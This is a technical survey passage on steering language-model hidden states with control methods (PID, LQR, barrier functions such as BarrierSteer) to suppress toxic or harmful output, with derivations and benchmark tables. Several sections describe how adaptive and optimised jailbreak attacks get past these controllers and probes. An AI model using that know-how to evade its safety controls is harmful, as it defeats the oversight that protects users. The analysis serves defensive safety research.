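LiSeCo and activation capping respond only to the current error, not its history. PID control, which engineers use in systems from factories to aircraft, has three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the sum of past errors, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing.

The proportional term alone left Boyd's heated plate slightly below its target in the cold room. It supplies extra heat only while the plate is too cold, so if the plate reached its target, the extra heat would stop and the plate would cool again. A higher gain (more watts per degree) makes this lasting error smaller but never zero, and can make the temperature oscillate.

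An integral term grows while any shortfall remains, so the plate's temperature can settle only when the shortfall is zero. By then the term may be large enough to make the temperature overshoot. The derivative term counteracts this by reducing the heat when the shortfall is shrinking quickly.

In PID steering, Nguyen and colleagues count layers instead of seconds:

u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·(r(0) + ... + r(k−1)) + Kd·(r(k) − r(k−1))

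Here r(k) is the error at layer k, given by that layer's difference-of-means vector, and the gains Kp, Ki and Kd set the strength of the three terms. In the version tested on toxicity, the error is measured after steering the earlier layers. If the errors at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2 along some direction, and the gains are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the third push is 1 × 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 3) + 0.05 × (2 − 3) = 2.65.

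To analyse this, Nguyen and colleagues approximate the effect of a layer on the average error e as

e(k+1) = A(k)(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

where A(k) describes how the layer transforms small differences and w(k) is everything the approximation leaves out. Treat these as single numbers, with A = 0.9 and w = 1.1. With only a proportional term and a gain of 0.5, the error settles at 2, because 0.9 × (2 − 1) + 1.1 = 2. With an integral term as well, the push can settle at about 1.22, which cancels w and leaves no error.

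This result depends on several assumptions. The proof for the proportional and integral terms requires M × (|1 − Kp| + Ki) to be less than 1, where M is the most that any layer can amplify a difference. If a layer can triple a difference, for example, |1 − Kp| and Ki must add up to less than a third. The integral term can cancel only the part of w that lies in directions the layer's matrix A(k) can produce. The error also takes many steps to approach its final value, and a language model has only a few dozen layers. The demonstrations included an untrained network with 150 layers, which gave the error more steps to settle.

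Skifstad and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that r(k) comes from the example prompts, so PID steering is in effect open-loop. The integral term removes a lasting error from the average of the examples but can't respond to the error that a particular user's prompt causes. PID steering is better understood as an improved way to compute a fixed vector for each layer.

The controller works fairly well in that role. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama3-8B and from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma2-2B. A version with only a proportional term reduced it to 1.21% and 0.68%. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, so they are at best weak evidence that the extra terms help.

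### Planning across layers

Activation-LQR combines a live measurement with a prediction of how later layers will transform each push. LQR stands for "linear quadratic regulator", a method that Kalman introduced in 1960. Skifstad and colleagues start from a reference path, the average hidden state at each layer for prompts with the desired behaviour. Close to this path, each layer changes a small deviation d approximately as a fixed matrix would:

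d(k+1) ≈ A(k)d(k) + u(k)

A(k) is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. The controller minimises a total penalty summed over the layers. If d and u are single numbers, each layer adds Q·d² for the deviation d from the target and R·u² for the correction u.

The solution works backwards from the last layer. Let S(k) be the cost, from layer k onwards, of a deviation of 1 at that layer. The Riccati recursion gives the gain K, which is the size of the push per unit of deviation:

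K(k) = A(k)·S(k+1) / (S(k+1) + R)

S(k) = Q + A(k)²·R·S(k+1) / (S(k+1) + R)

Suppose A, Q and R are all 1, and S is 1 at the end. The gain is 0.5 one layer before the end, 0.6 two layers before, and about 0.615 three layers before. Earlier corrections are stronger because an error there would persist through more layers. If R, the penalty on corrections, is raised to 10, the gain one layer before the end drops from 0.5 to about 0.09.

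In the actual model, K(k) is a large matrix, and the controller applies

u(k) = (β(k) − v·z(k)) K(k)v

where z(k) is the current hidden state, v is the direction of the feature at that layer, scaled to length 1, and β(k) is the target strength. Because K(k) and v don't change during generation, the product K(k)v is also fixed. Feedback therefore changes only how hard the controller pushes at each layer and whether it pushes forwards or backwards along one line. Unlike activation capping, it also pulls back a state that has more of the desired feature than the target specifies.

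Computing Jacobians for every token is far too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once, in advance. This makes sense only if a layer responds to small changes in much the same way whatever the prompt. They checked this on Gemma-2-2B by comparing 50 Jacobians at each layer and scoring from 0 to 1 how closely the directions with the largest effects aligned. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in the early and late layers but lower in the middle layers, where it was only about 0.5 even for prompts about the same topic. The fixed gains are therefore least accurate in the middle layers, where a controller might otherwise work best because, as Cheng and Amo Alonso found, properties such as sentiment are easiest to read there.

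Skifstad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the state can be from the reference path:

‖d(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖·‖d(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖·(‖ε(i)‖ + ½L(i)‖d(i)‖²)

The sum runs over the earlier layers i. Φ(k,i) describes how the controlled model carries a deviation from layer i to layer k. We need ε(i) because the reference path is an average, so the model wouldn't follow it exactly even if it started on it. L(i) measures how strongly layer i curves away from its linear approximation.

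If each controlled layer halves the hidden state's deviation from the reference path and adds a new error of at most 0.1, the deviation eventually stays below about 0.2. If each layer removes only 5% of the deviation and adds the same error, the limit is 2. The bound is loose partly because it adds the sizes of all the errors as if they never cancelled out. The curvature term also grows with the square of the deviation, so doubling the deviation quadruples the term. The bound is therefore least informative for unusual or adversarial prompts.

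In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the actual errors stayed within the bound, but Skifstad and colleagues estimated L from the largest value in a sample of runs, so an unseen prompt could produce a larger one. The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the deviation in every direction, whereas the controller in the formula above responds only to the part along v. The bound helps explain what causes errors, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the errors of the controller they used.

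It nevertheless performed very well in toxicity tests. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations, followed by accuracy on MMLU. Skifstad and colleagues built "Live PID" for comparison. It uses the PID formula but computes the error from the current hidden state.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 4.16 / 54.5 | 5.14 / 66.0 | 3.26 / 79.4 | 3.72 / 82.5 |
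| Fixed vector | 1.10 / 35.8 | 0.56 / 47.8 | 0.16 / 61.2 | – |
| PID steering | 0.86 / 54.0 | 0.70 / 66.8 | 3.52 / 78.5 | – |
| Live PID | 0.80 / 53.2 | 0.66 / 65.8 | 0.60 / 78.6 | 0.28 / 82.5 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18 / 53.6 | 0.12 / 67.1 | 0.12 / 78.5 | 0.22 / 82.8 |

On Qwen-2.5-14B, the fixed vector reduced toxicity almost as much as Activation-LQR but lowered the MMLU score by 18 percentage points. PID steering didn't help on that model, but its live variant did. Live PID and Activation-LQR differed more on the smallest models. On Llama-3.2-1B, both nearly eliminated toxicity, but live PID raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, from 9 to 192. Activation-LQR raised it only to 12, presumably because its cost function discourages large changes to the hidden state. On Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, Activation-LQR reduced toxicity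 from 5.64% to 1.12%, a smaller improvement than on most of the other models.

These tests used ordinary sentence openings, and the unsteered models produced toxic continuations only about 3% to 6% of the time. The tests show that the controller can suppress occasional toxic output in normal use, which is much easier than resisting someone who is trying to cause it.

Steering for truthfulness did more harm to general performance. Skifstad and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Activation-LQR raised this score on Qwen-2.5-32B from 55.3% to 84.7%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. Live PID reached 78.5% and kept MMLU at 79.2%. Qwen-2.5-14B also lost about 7 points on MMLU under Activation-LQR, though Llama-3-8B lost none. MMLU accuracy may have fallen because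 the feature partly represents a reluctance to give the expected answer, which helps on questions about myths but hurts when the expected answer is correct.

### When the measured feature is not the behaviour

Feedback can correct any disturbance that appears in the measurement, including errors in the designer's model of the layers. But it also makes the state follow the sensor's errors, as with the faulty thermometer on Boyd's plate. A higher gain makes the state follow those errors more closely. A better controller can't compensate for a bad probe, because it only makes the probe's score match the target more exactly.

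In the LiSeCo example, the corrected state (2.04, −0.28) scores 5, as do (−1, 2) and every other state on the same line. The controller treats them all as equally safe. If some of them lead to harmful text, a stronger push or a more accurate model of the layers won't help. Optimised attacks like those of Alotaibi and Ahmed exploit this weakness.

The controllers described here also start over with each token. Even the integral term in PID steering sums errors across layers, not across tokens. If each token of a harmful answer is close enough to the target, the errors don't build up to trigger a stronger correction later. Controllers with learned value functions try to address this by estimating how the whole answer will turn out.

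Feedback control of robot models depends on the sensor in the same way. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) adapts Activation-LQR to models that predict both what a robot's camera will see and how the robot should move. When the researchers changed the camera angle in simulated tasks, the model Cosmos-Policy succeeded 46% of the time without steering, 49% with a fixed vector and 59% with feedback. When the camera images were noisy, it succeeded 27% of the time without steering, 67% with the fixed vector and 59% with feedback. In another model, LingBot-VA, the hidden states for normal and disturbed inputs largely overlapped, and feedback changed the average success rate by only about 3 points in either direction, which is within the margin of error.

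## Barrier functions: keeping the state inside a safe set

Keeping a model's state inside a safe set doesn't require full controllability. If the state moves continuously, a controller can keep it inside as long as, at every point on the edge of the set, some permitted input stops it from moving outwards. For example, brakes can keep a trolley from hitting a wall even though they can't move it to any position we choose. Engineers call a set forward invariant if a system that starts in it always stays in it.

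Many sets that designers would like to use don't have this property. Suppose that in the earlier system, x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with u between −1 and 1, harm begins when x goes above 2 or below −2. From x = 2, the best permitted input leads to 3, so no controller can keep x between −2 and 2 from every starting point in that range. A controller can do this for the range from −1 to 1, because from x = 1 the input u = −1 leads back to 1, and the same holds in reverse at −1. The designer therefore has to set the limits at −1 and 1, even though harm begins only beyond −2 and 2.

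### The barrier condition

To turn this into a rule for a controller, the designer chooses a function b(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller then has to satisfy

b' ≥ −αb

where b' is the rate of change of b and α is a positive number. If α is 0.5, b may fall by 5 per second when it is 10, by 0.5 per second when it is 1, and not at all when it is 0. As a result, b never drops below b(0)e^(−αt), which is always positive if the system starts inside. If something has pushed the state outside, b is negative and the condition forces it to rise. A function b is a control barrier function if some permitted input satisfies the condition at every state in the safe set.

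For a system x' = f(x) + g(x)u, the chain rule gives b' = L_f b + L_g b·u. The Lie derivative L_f b is the effect of the drift on b, and L_g b is the effect of each unit of input. The condition is therefore linear in u, which makes it easy to find the permitted input closest to the input u0 that the system would otherwise receive:

minimise ‖u − u0‖² subject to L_f b + L_g b·u ≥ −αb

This is a quadratic program, and with a single constraint its solution is

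u = u0 + max(0, (−αb − L_f b − L_g b·u0) / ‖L_g b‖²) L_g b

As in LiSeCo, this is the shortest correction that satisfies the constraint, but here the constraint applies to the score's rate of change instead of the score itself.

Engineers also use such filters on machines that take commands from a language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of these systems, describes the filter as the core mechanism for overriding or adjusting the model's commands before the machine carries them out. In these systems, b can be, for example, the distance to a wall, which a sensor measures directly. Nobody has a comparable formula for harmful text, so b has to come from a classifier.

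### When the input acts with a delay or has a limit

Suppose the wall is 10 metres along the trolley's track, so b = 10 − x1, where x1 is the trolley's position. Then b' = −x2, where x2 is its velocity. The force u doesn't appear in b', because force changes position only by changing velocity. It first appears in the second derivative, b'' = −u, so b has relative degree two. L_g b is therefore zero, and the formula above would divide by zero.

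The usual remedy is to define a second function,

b1 = b' + αb = α(10 − x1) − x2

and keep it above zero as well. This amounts to a speed limit of α times the distance to the wall. The force affects b1 directly, so the controller can apply the barrier condition to b1.

The brakes can enforce the speed limit only if α is small enough. A trolley moving at the speed limit has to decelerate at α² times its distance from the wall. With α = 1, the limit at 10 metres from the wall is 10 metres per second, and the required deceleration is 10 metres per second squared. If the brakes can manage only 1 metre per second squared, the trolley needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall. With α = 0.3, the limit at 10 metres is 3 metres per second, and the required deceleration is 0.9 metres per second squared, which the brakes can manage.

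In general, an input of size at most U can raise b' by at most U‖L_g b‖. The controller can therefore satisfy the barrier condition only if

L_f b + U‖L_g b‖ ≥ −αb

If this fails anywhere in the safe set, the quadratic program has no solution there and the guarantee no longer holds. The designer then needs a smaller safe set, a more cautious α or a stronger input. In language models, however, large pushes damage the text, so a designer would want to prove that a small push is always enough. None of the barrier methods for hidden states described below includes such a proof.

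### Filtering the choice of token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied a barrier function to a language model without changing its hidden states. They treated the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token as the input. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, develop the method and test it on the task of keeping a text positive in tone. They compute b with a separate sentiment classifier, as the score for "positive" minus the higher of the scores for "neutral" and "negative". A token may follow the text only if

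b(text + token) ≥ γ·b(text)

This is the barrier condition for a system that moves in steps, with γ = 1 − α. If b is 0.6 and γ is 0.4, the next token must keep b at 0.24 or above. With γ = 0, the filter rejects only tokens that would make b negative, and with γ = 1 it rejects every token that would lower b.

The filter sets the probability of each rejected token to zero and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that no other way of meeting the condition changes the probabilities less, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Random sampling can never pick a rejected token, because its probability is zero.

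The guarantee depends on at least one token passing the test at every step, which Miyaoka and Inoue assume rather than prove. It applies to the classifier's score, not the actual tone of the text. The classifier learned from complete texts but has to judge fragments such as "It is a". The filter may also reject a sentence that starts with a criticism and ends with a compliment. To reduce this problem, a second version checks blocks of several tokens at a time.

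In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B continued 50 five-token openings from Reddit. The classifier scored all the openings as positive, but the model's unfiltered continuations as not positive. Another language model then rated the filtered texts from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
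| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

The results hardly differ between γ = 0 and γ = 0.8, so limiting how fast the score may fall added little to rejecting tokens that make it negative, at least in texts of 30 new tokens. With γ = 1, the texts became much more positive but also stranger. In one that began "I agree with you on", the classifier's score rose with every token, as the filter required, but the text stopped making sense and ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely" and "#fun".

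### Controlling one token through the layers

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, instead act on hidden states and treat the layers as time steps. They put one extra token in front of the prompt and use a controller to set how its hidden state changes from layer to layer. The other tokens pass through the model as usual, but they can attend to the controlled token.

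The barrier function is b = c − toxicity, where c is the highest permitted toxicity. A classifier uses the last token's hidden state to estimate the toxicity score the text would get with the predicted next token added. This function has relative degree two, like the trolley's distance from the wall. A push moves the first token, which changes how attention moves the last token, and b changes only when the last token moves. Silvestre and colleagues therefore also use b1.

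Their main result is that b is a valid second-order barrier function for almost every choice of the model's attention weights, provided that the toxicity score has a non-zero gradient on the edge of the safe set and beyond it. The main step shows that pushes on the first token can move the last token in any direction. The proof follows the pattern of Mishra and colleagues' proof about steered states. The determinant of the matrix that carries a push from one token to the other is an analytic function of the weights, so finding one choice of weights that makes it non-zero proves that it is non-zero for almost every choice. Weights that make every token attend equally to all the others meet this condition.

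But a non-zero effect can still be tiny. In each attention head, the effect of a push is proportional to the last token's attention weight on the first token. If attention were spread evenly over 1,500 tokens, that weight would be 1/1,500, and the controller might need a very large push. Silvestre and colleagues put no limit on the size of the push, leave the design of a controller to others, and report no experiments.

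Their model of a transformer is continuous, as if the transformer had infinitely many layers that each made an infinitely small change. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) explains when this is justified for residual networks, whose layers add to the state instead of replacing it. If the weights vary with depth in a known way and suitable smoothness conditions hold, a network can match the continuous system as closely as desired, but greater accuracy generally requires more layers. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and an operator can't add more to improve the match.

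The guarantee also covers only one forward pass at a time, because time is counted in layers and the count restarts with every token. It holds for a pass only if that pass starts in the safe set.

### BarrierSteer

ODESteer (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses a barrier function on hidden states. According to *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026), it treats the usual addition of a steering vector as a single step along a path defined by a differential equation. ODESteer takes several smaller steps and recomputes the direction as it goes. Its barrier function is the logarithm of the ratio between a hidden state's probability among desirable examples and its probability among undesirable ones. Tran and colleagues point out that ODESteer uses this function to choose a direction, not as a constraint that the state must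 satisfy.

Tran and colleagues' own method, BarrierSteer, does impose a constraint. They train several small neural networks b1, b2 and so on (here simply numbered barriers, four in most experiments) on hidden states from layer 20. Each state has the label "safe" or "unsafe", which it inherits from the whole answer. The training loss for a safe state h is the sum of

max(0, −bk(h))

over all the barriers, so every barrier should be non-negative there. For an unsafe state, the loss is

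max(0, min bk(h) + δ)

so at least one barrier should be −δ or lower, where δ is a small positive number. If two barriers give an unsafe state the values 0.5 and 0.2, and δ is 0.1, the loss is 0.3. Training can reduce it by lowering the second barrier, without touching the first.

This loss teaches the networks to classify states. It doesn't test whether any input could hold the model inside the resulting set, which is what makes a function a control barrier function. BarrierSteer gets around this by assuming very simple dynamics:

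h' = u

This formulation assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as the controller chooses, with no drift and no limit on the control input u. Any smooth function can then serve as a barrier, as long as its gradient is nonzero where the controller needs it. The hard part is how the transformer itself moves the state from one token to the next, and the formulation represents this only by the latest observed step, v = h(t) − h(t−1).

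When a barrier is negative, the controller looks for the u closest to v that satisfies

∇b(h(t))·u + αb(h(t)) ≥ 0

and replaces the new state with h(t−1) + u. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, b(h) = 1 − h and α = 0.5. The previous state was 0.4 and the new one is 1.2, so v is 0.8 and b is −0.2. The gradient of b is −1, so the condition becomes −u − 0.1 ≥ 0, or u ≤ −0.1. The closest permitted value to 0.8 is −0.1, and the state becomes 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

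The controller has pushed the state back by 0.9. Of this, 0.8 cancels the movement towards danger, and only 0.1 comes from the violation. LiSeCo would have pushed the state by 0.2, just enough to reach the edge at 1. BarrierSteer therefore reacts more strongly to a state that is moving outwards fast.

It can also react too weakly. If the previous state was 2 and the new one is 2.2, then b is −1.2 and u must be at most −0.6. The state becomes 1.4, which is still unsafe. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one update may not bring the state into the safe set.

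BarrierSteer also differs from the usual barrier method by leaving the state unchanged when all the barriers are non-negative. It allows a step that takes b from 0.9 to 0.01, although the barrier condition with α = 0.5 would forbid it. The controller acts only after the newly computed state has left the safe set, but before the later layers process it.

### Merging several constraints

A safety layer may need separate barriers for different kinds of harm. With many constraints, the quadratic program becomes slow to solve, so Tran and colleagues merge them into one smooth function:

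B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb1) + e^(−κb2) + ...)

B is always below the smallest barrier, so if B is non-negative, all the barriers are too. A larger κ brings B closer to the smallest barrier. If two barriers have the values 0.5 and 0.2, B is 0.195 for κ = 10 but −0.354 for κ = 1. With κ = 1, the state therefore counts as unsafe under B even though it is safe under both barriers.

One test used 14 neural-network barriers trained on Qwen2-1.5B, each for a different category of harm. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% without steering to 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14 merged. Replacing the neural networks with linear probes raised the merged result to 2.9%, which suggests that curved boundaries help.

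But the 0.9% result depended heavily on κ, which was set to 0.01. With κ from 5 to 50, B follows the smallest barrier much more closely, but the merged controller left between 7.6% and 9.0% of answers harmful, worse than a typical single barrier. The formula for B may explain why the small κ did better. With 14 barriers and κ = 0.01, B is about 264 below their average. Unless the barriers have values in the hundreds, B is strongly negative almost everywhere, and the controller pushes very hard whenever it acts. The test measured only harmful answers, so it doesn't show what such pushes did to harmless ones.

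### Theorem 1 and its conditions

Tran and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that the update satisfies ∇B·u + αB ≥ 0. If the barriers are smooth and the state moves as h' = u during the step, a state inside the merged safe set stays inside, and a state outside it has its violation reduced to at most e^(−α) times its previous value at each step.

The second part guarantees little when α is small. With α = 0.01, a violation is guaranteed to shrink by about 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens. In the one-number example, nearly all of the correction went to cancelling the outward movement, so it would have been almost as large with α = 0.01. This is probably also why small values of α work in practice.

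In the theorem, a state h moves by u from its current position. The software instead evaluates the barrier at the new token's state but applies u to the previous token's state. The two procedures agree closely only if the states are near each other or the barrier is nearly linear between them. This is a substantial assumption, because consecutive tokens can be quite different words.

Even if the guarantee holds, it applies only to the learned barriers, and Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee for text. The training data can't cover every hidden state, and the layers above layer 20 may still turn an apparently safe state into harmful text.

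### BarrierSteer under attack

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 kinds of harmful behaviour kept out of the training data. The "known attacks" in the table are the nine attack methods they also used to produce the training data. They did not use the adaptive attack in training; it optimises its prompts against the model while BarrierSteer is running. The last two columns show the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model refused, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the figure without BarrierSteer, then with it.

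| Model | Known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless questions refused | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

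The barriers stopped nearly all known attacks, which shows that they generalise to new harmful requests when the style of attack is familiar. This is little evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. On Gemma, known attacks never worked, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time.

Even the 53% is probably too favourable to the defence. It has a standard deviation of 23 points between runs and comes from the best of seven values of α. At the other six, the adaptive attack succeeded between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 70% with no defence. Tran and colleagues say these main results use α = 0.01, but their more detailed results show that the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama come from α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma and 61% on Ministral.

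Raising α usually makes the model harder to attack, but at a price. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B:

| α | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless questions refused | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

The change was more abrupt on Ministral. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 19.6% to 11.3%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 21% to 68% and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.6% to 10.3%. Llama2-7B was much less sensitive, and at α = 0.1 it resisted the adaptive attack with almost no side effects. An operator would therefore have to find the limit on α separately for each model.

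Qwen's drop in accuracy on GSM8K is harder to explain. Accuracy was still only 13.0% with α = 0.001, and three other steering methods scored between 12.4% and 13.1%. The cause may be something all four methods share rather than the strength of the barrier's correction.

BarrierSteer's success on Gemma evidently depends on the direction and size of each correction as well as on detecting danger. When Tran and colleagues used the barriers only to decide when to add a fixed vector, known attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time. Using them only to decide when to remove a fixed direction lowered the rate to 12.5%, and the full method reduced it to zero.

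The computation takes little time. With merged barriers, each steered token took an extra 2.4 milliseconds on Qwen2-1.5B. SaP, an earlier method that searches for a safe state by trial steps, needed 191 milliseconds. Over a whole set of answers, BarrierSteer increased generation time from 35.3 to 39.4 seconds.

### Keeping a distance from the edge

A barrier condition allows the state to come arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe set, as long as it slows down as it approaches. Near the edge, a state that counts as safe may be unsafe if the classifier is slightly wrong or something disturbs the state. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends the first-token controller to keep b above a margin ε instead of just above zero.

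They do this with a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as the state approaches the margin. One of their choices is

V(b) = ln(b / (b − ε))

The controller keeps V from growing too large by requiring that

V' ≤ −β(V − V(b*))

where b* is a comfortable distance from the edge and β sets how fast the controller restores it. With ε = 0.1, b* = 0.3 and β = 2, a state at b = 0.2 has to move away from the edge at a rate of at least 0.115. At b = 0.4, the state may approach the edge at a rate of up to 0.28. Singh and colleagues prove that b then never falls below its starting value or b*, whichever is lower.

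The proof requires a smooth toxicity classifier and a controller that updates its push continuously. It also requires that a prompt starting close to the margin already be moving away from it fast enough, so some prompts fall outside the guarantee from the start.

Pushes on the first token must also be able to move the last token in any direction. Silvestre and colleagues' result shows that this surjectivity condition holds at any single state for almost every set of weights. But the weights that fail may differ from state to state, so a given model may still fail the condition at some states. An operator would therefore have to check the condition for the actual model, over the entire region in which its hidden states move.

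The other main condition, non-degeneracy, is that the gradient of the toxicity score isn't zero. This can't hold everywhere, because normalisation in this model keeps each token's state on a closed surface, and a smooth score on such a surface always has a highest and a lowest point, where its gradient is zero. There may also be saddle points inside the safe set. At all these points, a push has no immediate effect on b1. Near them the effect is weak, so the controller needs a large push. For example, to raise the rate of change of b1 by 1, it needs a push of 2 if each unit of push adds 0.5, but a push of 100 if each unit adds only 0.01. If the push is limited, the quadratic program may have no solution, and Singh and colleagues claim no guarantee in that case.

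### How sensor error uses up the margin

Many classifiers aren't smooth, so Singh and colleagues let the controller use a smooth approximation. If the approximation is always within η of the original classifier, enforcing a margin of ε on the approximation guarantees a margin of at least ε − η on the original. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.03, the guaranteed margin is at least 0.07. With η = 0.15, the state can be outside the safe set even when the controller measures a margin of 0.1.

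The same subtraction applies to the difference between a classifier's score and the real harmfulness of the text, but nobody knows η in that case. It has to be the largest error at any state the model can reach, and the average error on test data can be far smaller. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, optimised attacks moved harmful requests into the score range of harmless ones, which shows that the largest error can be as wide as the gap the probe is supposed to measure. A margin large enough to cover that error would leave hardly any safe states.

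A margin helps more against small errors and disturbances than against large ones. Singh and colleagues compared their filter with an ordinary barrier filter in a simulation with two tokens that move on a circle and a single attention head. In 150 trials without disturbances, neither filter let the state cross the edge of the safe set, and the state's median closest distance to the edge was 0.340 with their filter and 0.080 with the ordinary one. When an adversary disturbed the input by up to 0.1, the state crossed the edge in 18% of trials with their filter and 55% with the ordinary one. With disturbances of up to 0.2, it crossed in 65% and 78% of trials.

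Even without disturbances, 2 of the 150 trials (1.3%) breached the margin of 0.1, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the simulation updates the push at intervals, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. They haven't confirmed this by shortening the intervals. A real transformer has a fixed number of layers, so its intervals can't be shortened.

Keeping the larger distance also required much stronger pushes, with a typical size of 24.2 compared with 0.43 for the ordinary filter. Such strong pushes don't harm a point on a circle, but they would probably harm a language model's text, since strong pushes on hidden states tend to damage both coherence and refusal.

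### Which guarantees reach the text

For each method, the table shows what its theorem covers and under what conditions.

| Method | Activation | Classifier's score | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBF-LLM | Not covered | Stays non-negative after every token, if some token always passes | Covered only if the classifier judges every unfinished text correctly |
| First-token controller | Last token's state stays in the safe set during a pass, in a continuous model with unlimited pushes | Stays below the toxicity limit under the same conditions | Not covered for a real model |
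| BarrierSteer | Layer-20 state stays in the learned safe set or moves towards it, if h' = u | Any violation shrinks by a set factor per step under the same condition | Not covered |
| Barrier Lyapunov filter | Last token's state keeps its distance from the edge, as long as pushes have an effect | Stays below the toxicity limit by at least ε under the same conditions | Not covered |

CBF-LLM comes closest to a guarantee about text because its classifier evaluates the words the user will see and its filter acts on the final probabilities. The other methods act earlier, so sampling may still pick a token that their classifier didn't account for. A designer could combine the two approaches, using a controller on the hidden states to make safe continuations likely and a token filter to exclude the remaining unsafe ones. The filter would then reject fewer tokens, but it would still need a classifier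 that can detect harm in an unfinished sentence.

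## Compared with fine-tuning the weights

To fine-tune a model for safety, a developer might pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the weights until the model produces such refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training favours the answers with high scores. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones (an adapter).

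In the equation x(k+1) = Layer(x(k) + u(k)), a controller chooses u(k), while fine-tuning replaces Layer and leaves u at zero. Every prompt then goes through the new layers, so fine-tuning needs no sensor at runtime and may still work on a request that a probe would miss. But nothing measures whether it works on that request, and changes meant for harmful requests can also affect harmless ones.

### When steering is a weight edit

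A developer can build some kinds of steering into the weights exactly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, derive this for the removal of a direction d of length 1. Attention and the MLP each end with a matrix W, which multiplies some vector z and adds the result to the hidden state. Removing d from that result gives

Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (I − ddᵀ)Wz

where I is the identity matrix and dᵀWz is the projection of Wz onto d. Replacing W with W' = (I − ddᵀ)W therefore has the same effect as removing d at runtime. The developer has to do this for every matrix that writes to the hidden state, including the one that supplies the tokens' initial vectors. With d = (0.6, 0.8), the matrix I − ddᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), just as directional ablation does.

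The developer can store a fixed push as a bias, a constant vector that the layer adds for every token, but not in W, because Wz depends on z and the push doesn't. An open-loop controller that always acts is therefore equivalent to a small change in the model's parameters.

This doesn't work for a controller that depends on the measured state. Suppose a controller like LiSeCo keeps the projection onto (0.6, 0.8) at 3 or below. The state (2, 1) has a projection of 2, so the controller leaves it unchanged. The state (4, 2) has a projection of 4, so the controller changes it to (3.4, 1.2). No matrix can do both, because a matrix that leaves (2, 1) unchanged also leaves its double, (4, 2), unchanged. Adding a bias doesn't help, because the controller also leaves (0, 0) unchanged, so the bias would have to be zero.

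The developer could still add this controller to the model as an extra neuron that computes max(0, w·h − 3), with w = (0.6, 0.8), and subtracts that multiple of w from h. Adding BarrierSteer would take much more than one neuron, because its correction also depends on the previous token's state and on the gradient of a neural network.

### AxBench and what has changed since

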